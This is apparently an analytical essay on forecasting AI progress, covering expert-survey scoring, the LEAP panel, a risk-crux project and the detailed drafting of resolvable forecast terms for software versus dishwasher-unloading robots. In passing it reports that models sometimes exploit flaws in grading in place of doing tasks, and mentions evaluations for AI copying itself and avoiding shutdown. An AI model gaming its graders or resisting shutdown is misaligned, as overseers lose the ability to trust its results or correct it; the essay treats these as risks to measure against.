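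Levermore also tested whether respondents knew which milestones would come early. When he randomly shuffled the forecasts among the milestones, the score worsened to 0.31. He took this as slight evidence that respondents could tell which areas would progress fastest, though he found that text and coding had progressed faster than they expected, and games and robotics more slowly.

The shuffle makes the respondents look better than they were. Someone who expected nine milestones to arrive, but had no idea which, could have given every milestone a 28% chance and would have scored 0.22. Knowledge of order therefore improved the respondents' score by only about 0.01. Levermore's method rounds their probabilities down, which he thinks worsened their score by 5% to 10%, so they may have known a little more.

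Readers disputed several of his rulings in the comments on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. These were the main ones about sorting, coding and StarCraft:

- The sorting milestone requires a system to "learn" to sort lists much longer than any in its training data, "the way Neural GPUs can do for addition". (Neural GPUs are a type of neural network.) Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts insisted that language models don't count. Levermore relied on a different kind of program, a learned sorting algorithm that handled up to a billion numbers, and Stein-Perlman deferred to him.
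- The Python milestone includes writing a sorting program when "given only" a description of a sorted list and some examples. OpenAI's Codex could write one, but had seen plenty of sorting code in training. Levermore argued that "given" refers to what the system receives when it does the task. Stein-Perlman, at least at first, thought Codex had been given too much.
- The StarCraft milestone requires beating "the best human Starcraft 2 players" at least half the time, "given a video of the screen". By 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar could beat 99.8% of players, including professionals, but not reliably the very best, and it didn't work from video. Levermore first ruled that it had succeeded, then changed his mind after Alexander objected. Another reader replied that AlphaStar had played under a speed limit, and that a lab could probably have removed the limit and added video if it had wanted to.

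The last argument is about what "feasible" means, because nobody had built the system in question. The Angry Birds milestone has the same problem. Levermore thought that if the top labs had spent a year on it and three other unmet milestones, there was a 40% to 50% chance they would have achieved two of the four.

The StarCraft ruling did not affect the Brier score because Levermore had treated the forecast as 50%, which gets the same penalty whichever way the milestone resolves. The score rose from 0.19 to 0.21 when he revised his rulings, entirely because he decided that AI could explain its moves in games, which he had counted as a 10% forecast.

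Respondents expected the StarCraft and sorting milestones within a few months of each other. Which came first could depend on whether AlphaStar counts as meeting the StarCraft milestone. If it does, StarCraft came first, in 2019. If it doesn't, but the sorting program meets its milestone, sorting came first. If a strict reader rejects both, the order is still unresolved.

Even one person can rule inconsistently on whether a milestone has been reached. In his table for the 2016 survey, Alexander says AI could transcribe speech as well as a typical human in 2022, but in his table for the 2022 survey he marks the same milestone as not yet reached.

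### What experts expect now

The Grace surveys are too old to show what experts think today. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since 2025, is a better source. Every month it surveys computer scientists, economists and other experts, along with members of the public and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-term questions (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

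*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives the most recent results on general AI, from April and May 2026. The panel's definition of AGI uses both tasks and occupations, rather than just one. A commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It may cost up to five times as much as human labour.

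The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists and, if so, expected this in 2050. The median expert also expected AI to reach 80% success on eight-hour software tasks by 2030. The gap between the two 50% dates is about 27 years, because counting the cases where panellists don't agree before 2100 moves the later date from 2050 to about 2057. Leaving those cases out gives a gap of 20 years. Both figures are differences between medians, so neither is the panel's forecast of the gap.

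These forecasts may already be too slow. The median expert expected METR's longest 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR reported 3.1 hours while the survey was still open.

The wording of a LEAP question also led to a reporting error. In the first survey, panellists estimated what share of the panel would describe progress as "rapid" at the end of 2030, and the experts' average answer was 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But a panellist who is certain that 23 colleagues in 100 will call progress rapid gives the same answer as one who sees a 23% chance that all of them will and otherwise none will. The institute corrected its report after readers complained, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

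LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) improves one old milestone with a question on whether AI will "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize problem. The Navier–Stokes proof clearly meets that wording, regardless of how much the mathematicians contributed.

Forecasts over a single year do better on dates, but they can still get relative speeds wrong. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast in a survey of 413 people about 2025 was a score of 1.1 on a set of open-ended machine learning problems, and the actual score was 1.13. On the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified, forecasters expected 88% and the best system got 80.9%. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that AI improved faster than forecasters expected on a cybersecurity test. These last two errors were in opposite directions, so they would have added up in a forecast of which test would reach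 some high score first.

### Looking for a question that divides two camps

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a project with 11 people who were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about it. Over eight weeks, they read, argued and looked for "cruxes", questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds about the risk by 2100. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

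The sceptics' median probability of catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Participants expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7. Progress in many ordinary capabilities and AI's near-term economic effects were weak cruxes. A forecast about which of two benchmarks AI will master first might be resolvable but have almost no bearing on what these people disagree about.

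The worried and sceptical groups differed much more about a long gap between AI surpassing people and AI displacing them. Both groups gave close to a 90% chance that AI would surpass people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Someone who holds both of the sceptics' median forecasts must give at least a 40% chance to a gap of more than 350 years.

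A claim about the gap between those two milestones would separate the groups far better than the 2030 questions, but if the sceptics are right, no participant will live long enough to see it confirmed. The institute doesn't think its list of near-term cruxes is the best possible and has invited others to improve it. It also didn't measure how strongly the answers to its questions depend on one another, which anyone combining several questions would need to know.

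### When respondents give only dates

Most surveys collect a separate date for each milestone, and separate dates don't determine the probability that one milestone will arrive before another. The Grace surveys have another problem, because each respondent in 2023 saw only four of the 39 tasks. If the tasks were assigned evenly, only about 20 people gave dates for both tasks in any given pair. The predicted order therefore comes mostly from comparing different groups' answers.

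The predicted order can depend on who answers. In a 2016 survey, researchers who had studied in Asia expected truck driving and retail sales to be automated at nearly the same time, in about ten years. Those who had studied in North America expected truck driving to be automated almost ten years before retail sales.

LEAP surveys many of the same people each month, which helps with comparing their forecasts. But its fourth survey, described in Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, covered AI research, and a different survey covered robotics. Comparing LEAP forecasts for automated research and robot-run factories therefore means combining answers from different months, and opinions may have changed in between.

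Surveys are good evidence of which capabilities experts consider hard and how much their views depend on wording, but weak evidence of which capabilities will arrive first. This is true even when the predicted gap is long. The predicted order of folding laundry and proving theorems was wrong despite a gap of 38 years. A survey could measure beliefs about order directly by asking each person which of two milestones will come first, and by how many months. If the same people also gave a date for each milestone, readers could check whether their answers were consistent.

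## One forecast drafted from first sentence to final terms

A claim about order is easiest to write when one of its milestones has already arrived. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and Epoch AI's newsletter two days later gave it a record score of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Fable is a closed model, so Anthropic keeps its weights (the numbers a model learns in training) to itself. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. A first draft could read:

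*Closed models will not precede open-weight models at a score of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index by more than 12 months.*

The clock started on 9 November 2026, and open-weight models have until 9 November 2027. The only doubtful term is the number 174.

### Does 174 stay 174?

The index gives every model a capability and every benchmark a difficulty, and a model should score 50% on a benchmark when the two are equal. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that Epoch estimates all of these together and then stretches the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets exactly 130 and GPT-5 exactly 150. If c is a model's estimated capability before stretching, its score is

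130 + 20 × (c − c(Sonnet)) / (c(GPT-5) − c(Sonnet)).

Fable's score of 174 therefore puts it 2.2 times as far above Claude 3.5 Sonnet as GPT-5 is. If new test results increased GPT-5's estimated lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 5% and changed nothing else, Fable's score would fall to 171.9.

Epoch could also change the two fixed points. The "rough plan" in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* was to keep them, but Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that they "may be revisited", and that scores may shift slightly even for models with no new data. Some shifts are larger. GPT-6 Astra had 166 points in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* and 169 in the November newsletter. Closed models gained 24 points in the 15 months between GPT-5 and Fable 5.2, so a three-point difference is about two months of progress.

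The benchmarks change too. The first version of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, had errors in at least 40% of its questions, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Epoch rescaled the scores to account for the errors and uses only the second version for models tested on both.

The repair is to compare two models instead of comparing one model with a number. Any stretching of the scale moves both scores and leaves their order alone. The terms then become:

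- An open-weight model reaches the milestone if its score is at least as high as Fable 5.2's in every edition of the index over a period of 30 days.
- Its developer must have published the weights by 9 November 2027. Stolen or leaked weights don't count.
- Epoch has until 9 February 2028 to add the model to the index, and the 30 days may run past that date.
- If Epoch stops publishing the index, the resolver runs its public code on the last published data. If those data don't cover the leading open-weight models, the claim is annulled.

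Epoch AI's *Overview* notes that the code is in a public repository, which makes the fallback possible. The 30-day rule stops a model from qualifying through one lucky update. Statistical uncertainty remains, because the terms use only the middle of the 90% interval that Epoch publishes around each score.

A probability of about 90% seems reasonable for this claim. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points, according to Epoch AI, and the claim's margin is three times that. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists longer lags for particular skills, including six to seven months in cybersecurity, but those are also well inside the margin. The main risk to the forecast is that the companies behind the best open-weight models stop publishing their weights.

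### A harder pair

The hard case compares software with robots:

*AI that completes week-long software projects reliably will not precede a robot that unloads an unfamiliar dishwasher reliably by more than 24 months.*

The first thing to check is whether either has already happened, and the software half arguably has. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's November update found recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That is presumably METR's 50% horizon, and few people would call a 50% success rate reliable. But the draft sentence doesn't define "reliably", so someone could claim that the clock started in September.

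At 80% success, the 40-hour milestone was probably still ahead. Faisal gives the figures behind Naam's comparison of benchmarks with real work. The 80% horizons were 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, and Naam's estimates on METR's scale were 33 to 41 times higher, or between five and 11 hours. If horizons double every 3.6 months, as Faisal reports, they will reach 40 hours in seven to 11 months.

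That is too close for a question about the next several years, especially when the estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two. A threshold can also quickly become too low. In January 2026, Cotra gave about a 20% chance that the longest 50% horizon would exceed 40 hours by the end of the year, and by November the longest horizon was already around 40 hours. So the software milestone should be month-long projects, of roughly 160 hours. At the same pace, benchmark horizons would reach that length in the first half of 2028, and the horizons for OpenAI's and Google's own work would reach it in the second half of 2029.

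Robots don't seem to have reached their milestone. In October a humanoid robot cleaned a reporter's apartment for MarketWatch's *Can a $55,000 robot load the dishwasher?* (2026), but people at the headquarters of the company, Tau, were operating it remotely. Tau is open about this and keeps the service cheap because it wants the data. DeGeurin describes another home robot, Neo, that people steer using headsets. *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial* (闫, 2026) reports that a company in Wuhan planned to put 100 humanoids in ordinary households from the third quarter of 2026, but the article's evidence of their skills is a promotional video. No company appears to have published a success rate for unloading dishwashers in homes its robot hadn't seen before.

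### Attacking the draft

"Reliably" needs a number, and it should be the same for both milestones. Suppose each system gets 20 attempts and has to succeed at 16, or 80%. A robot that handles each item correctly 99% of the time would unload a 40-item dishwasher without a mistake only 67% of the time. To reach 80%, it can make only about one mistake per 180 items. The French towel-folding robot's 99.5% success rate would be just good enough if it carried over to dishes, but it may well not.

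If enough systems try, one is also likely to score 16 out of 20 by luck. A system with a true success rate of 60% has a 5% chance of passing, so if 20 such systems take the test, there is a 65% chance that at least one passes. Requiring a second pass, on 20 new tasks, cuts that to about 5%. A system with a true rate of 90% still has a 92% chance of passing twice. A system at exactly 80% has only a 40% chance, so the real standard is somewhat higher than 80%.

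"Completes" has to mean more than passing automated tests. Models sometimes exploit a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task, so METR has people review suspicious runs. Software maintainers also reject a lot of code that passes its tests. So professional reviewers should judge the work, ideally without knowing whether a person or an AI produced it.

Probably nobody else will run the tests, because METR doesn't promise to test every model and no similar organisation tests robots on dishwashers. The forecast's organisers will have to run both tests themselves, on a schedule. They can buy access to most AI models, but a robot's maker may refuse to take part, and the claim could then be judged false only because no robot was entered. The terms can annul the claim in that case.

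Next, a laboratory might announce that its robot can unload any dishwasher and release an impressive video. In October, ABC News relayed a robot maker's claims about similar chores, including chopping vegetables and stocking shelves. Barnett and Besiroglu's dishwasher terms already excluded any video or report without a malfunction rate. A stricter version requires the complete record of a test that the developer registered in advance, so that nobody can run ten trials and publish only the best one.

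A benchmark may be withdrawn, or may change enough to alter how a forecast resolves. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Nguyen and Fithian get different horizons by fitting a different curve to the same results. Counting finished projects doesn't require fitting a curve, and using the organisers' own projects avoids depending on another organisation's benchmark.

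If both milestones arrive in the same week, the claim is true whichever came first. Exact dates matter when the milestones arrive about 24 months apart. If the organisers test both kinds of system every April and October, the gap will usually be close to a multiple of six months, so it could easily fall within days of 24 months. Software might pass on 12 April 2028 and a robot on 18 April 2030, and the claim would then fail by six days because of the order in which the testers visited 20 kitchens. To prevent this, every success in a round is given the same date, the first of the month. Successes from other people's tests take the date of the next round, which also prevents a milestone from getting an earlier date just because it is tested more often.

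This makes the verdicts lopsided. The smallest gap that can fail is now 30 months. Each date can be up to about six months late, so a failure would mean that software really led by roughly 24 months or more, provided the rounds catch every capable system. A recorded gap of exactly 24 months counts as true, but could hide a real lead of almost 30. (The margin also passes the rule that N should exceed the combined uncertainty of the two dates, here 12 months.)

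The terms still need to ban remote operators explicitly, because several companies use them. They also need a limit on the robot's price to match the one on computing costs. Metaculus recommends adjusting prices for inflation in questions that run for ten years or more, which makes sense here too. It also recommends a headline that is no stronger or weaker than the criteria, so the headline should drop "reliably".

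### The final terms

*AI that completes 80% of month-long software projects will not precede a robot that unloads 80% of unfamiliar dishwashers by more than 24 months.*

1. Software milestone. One AI system attempts 20 software projects, once each, and succeeds at 16 or more. Each project is real work that took a skilled professional between 120 and 240 logged hours, and the finished work isn't public. An attempt succeeds if it passes tests written beforehand and at least two of three professional reviewers would accept it for use. The reviewers also judge the human version, without knowing which is which. If they reject the human version, the testers replace the project. Exploiting a flaw in the tests counts as failure.

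2. Robot milestone. One model of robot, running one version of its software, attempts to unload 20 dishwashers in 20 homes, once each, and succeeds at 16 or more. Neither the robot nor its maker has had access to those homes before. Each dishwasher holds at least 40 clean items that the household normally uses. A resident may spend ten minutes showing the robot where things go. An attempt succeeds if the robot then puts every item in the right place within an hour and breaks nothing.

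3. Elicitation limits. Developers and testers may adjust prompts, tools and settings on five practice projects or in five practice homes, and must then leave the system unchanged. The software system may use the internet, any tools and any number of copies of itself, for up to 30 days and $5,000 of computing per project at public prices. The robot may cost up to $100,000 and may use remote computers. During an attempt, nobody may guide, correct or remotely operate either system, choose among several results, or alter the kitchen. All amounts are in 2026 dollars, adjusted by the US consumer price index.

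4. Rounds. The organisers run both tests every April and October, starting in April 2027, until the claim settles. They test the leading systems that they can buy or rent, and any that developers enter. They may stop a test after the fifth failure. Until one milestone has arrived, they must hold both tests in a round or neither. Anyone else may run either test under these terms after registering it with the resolver.

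5. Evidence. A pass counts only if the same version passes again on 20 new projects or homes. The resolver must receive the complete records of both tests, including failures, within 120 days of the first pass. For robots, the records must include uncut video and logs of all remote connections.

6. Dating rule. A first pass in April or October takes the date of the first day of that month. A first pass in any other month takes the first day of the next round. The dates of release, announcement, confirmation and ruling don't matter, and later tests of an older system never move an arrival date back.

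7. Margin. The claim is true if the robot milestone's arrival date is earlier than the software milestone's, the same, or up to and including 24 months later. Otherwise it is false.

8. Last dates. The software milestone counts if its arrival date is no later than 1 October 2031, and the robot milestone if its arrival date is no later than 1 October 2033. If the software milestone misses its last date, the resolver annuls the claim, even if the robot milestone has arrived. The organisers also collect a separate forecast of whether the software milestone will arrive in time.

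9. Fallback. If the claim would otherwise be false, but no robot attempted a registered test in the last 12 months of the margin or in the round that ends it, the resolver annuls the claim. If the organisers can't continue, the resolver may appoint another organisation to run the same tests. If none will, and the claim hasn't settled, the resolver annuls it.

10. Resolver. A panel of three decides by majority. It consists of a software engineer, a robotics engineer and a person with experience of resolving forecasts. The organisers name them and three substitutes before forecasting opens. Nobody on the panel may have a stake in the claim or in a company that enters. The panel publishes its reasons within 30 days of receiving complete records. It follows the wording of these terms, and where the wording is ambiguous it considers the headline's intent for both milestones.

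11. Appeal. Any forecaster may appeal within 30 days of a ruling, on the ground that the panel misread the terms or overlooked evidence it had received in time. Three other people, whom the organisers also name in advance, decide within 60 days. Their decision is final.

12. Scoring. By 31 March 2027, each forecaster gives probabilities for three outcomes, assuming that the claim isn't annulled: the robot comes first or ties, software comes first by at most 24 months, and software comes first by more. The ranked probability score turns these into a penalty. Nobody is scored if the claim is annulled.

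### Four histories

Two forecasters enter, one fairly hopeful about robots and the other sceptical. The hopeful one gives the three outcomes probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30%, and so thinks the claim is 70% likely to be true. The sceptic gives them 10%, 20% and 70%, and so thinks it is 30% likely.

In the first history, a laboratory announces in January 2028 that its AI can do a month of programming in a day. It publishes no records, so the announcement does not count. The same system passes the April round with 17 out of 20 and passes again in June. In September 2029 a robot passes a registered test at a university, then passes again in November. The robot's arrival date is 1 October 2029, 18 months after the software's.

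In the second, software passes in October 2028. Robots enter every round and improve steadily, but the best one scores only 14 out of 20 in October 2030. A robot passes in January 2031, which counts as 1 April 2031. The gap is 30 months, so the claim is false. It became false when the margin ended on 1 October 2030, but the panel has to wait for any late records before announcing this.

In the third, a robot passes on 9 October 2029 and software passes three days later. Both pass again before the end of the year. The two arrival dates count as the same, so there is no need to argue about the three-day gap.

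In the fourth, software passes in April 2029, and a robot gets 15 out of 20 that October, just short of passing. Then a robot injures a resident in another trial. Insurers withdraw, and no robot attempts a test between January 2030 and the end of April 2031. The panel annuls the claim.

| History | Software milestone | Robot milestone | Verdict | Effective date | Hopeful forecaster's penalty | Sceptic's penalty |
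|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot follows in time | 1 Apr 2028 | 1 Oct 2029 | true | 1 Oct 2029 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| Robot is too late | 1 Oct 2028 | 1 Apr 2031 | false | 1 Oct 2030 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| Same week | 1 Oct 2029 | 1 Oct 2029 | true | 1 Oct 2029 | 0.73 | 1.30 |
| No robot is tested | 1 Apr 2029 | none | annulled | 1 Apr 2031 | none | none |

The sceptic can fairly object to annulment in the fourth history. A maker confident in its robot would have found a way to enter, so the lack of entries is some evidence that robots weren't ready, and annulment ignores it. But calling the claim false would let the sceptic win because of an insurance problem. It is hard to write a rule that separates unready robots from insurance problems without asking the panel to guess what an untested robot could have done.

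### What the precision cost

The most serious change came from raising the software threshold from a week to a month. That adds two doublings, or about seven months at the recent pace, while the dishwasher test is no harder, so robots have longer to catch up than in the original sentence. If the week-long milestone arrived in September 2026, as a generous reader might say, the original claim gave robots until September 2028. The final terms will probably give them until 2030 or later. Someone who disagreed with the original claim could reasonably agree with this one.

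The organisers could shorten the margin to 17 months to compensate, but that would assume the doubling time stays the same. It seems better to keep 24 months and tell forecasters that the new claim is easier to satisfy.

The software milestone also doesn't test judgement about what to build, because a person writes the brief for every project and someone has already shown that the project can be done. Models fell short on this kind of judgement in METR's November tests, though Faisal reports that one, Opus 5.5, came out "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations. Someone who doubts that AI can do a software engineer's whole job could accept a pass under these terms and still have those doubts.

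On the robot side, the original argument was probably about whether machines will learn to handle the physical world long after they master work on a computer, but a company could pass this test by training a robot only on dishwashers. Frandino (2026), in *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?*, describes the harder problem as the clutter and unpredictability of people's homes, and the test includes only the clutter that fits in a dishwasher. The test also allows an hour for a job that takes most people a few minutes, and a robot can pass while breaking a plate in one home out of five, which few households would call reliable.

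A broader robot test that also included laundry, cooking and tidying would be closer to the original disagreement. But each chore would need its own definition of success, and the panel would have to decide how many a robot must do. The present test is already expensive. Computing could cost $100,000 for one software system that completes all 20 projects, and as much again for the repeat, not including the reviewers' pay. Stopping after the fifth failure lowers the cost in the early rounds, since a system that succeeds at one project in five would attempt only about six.
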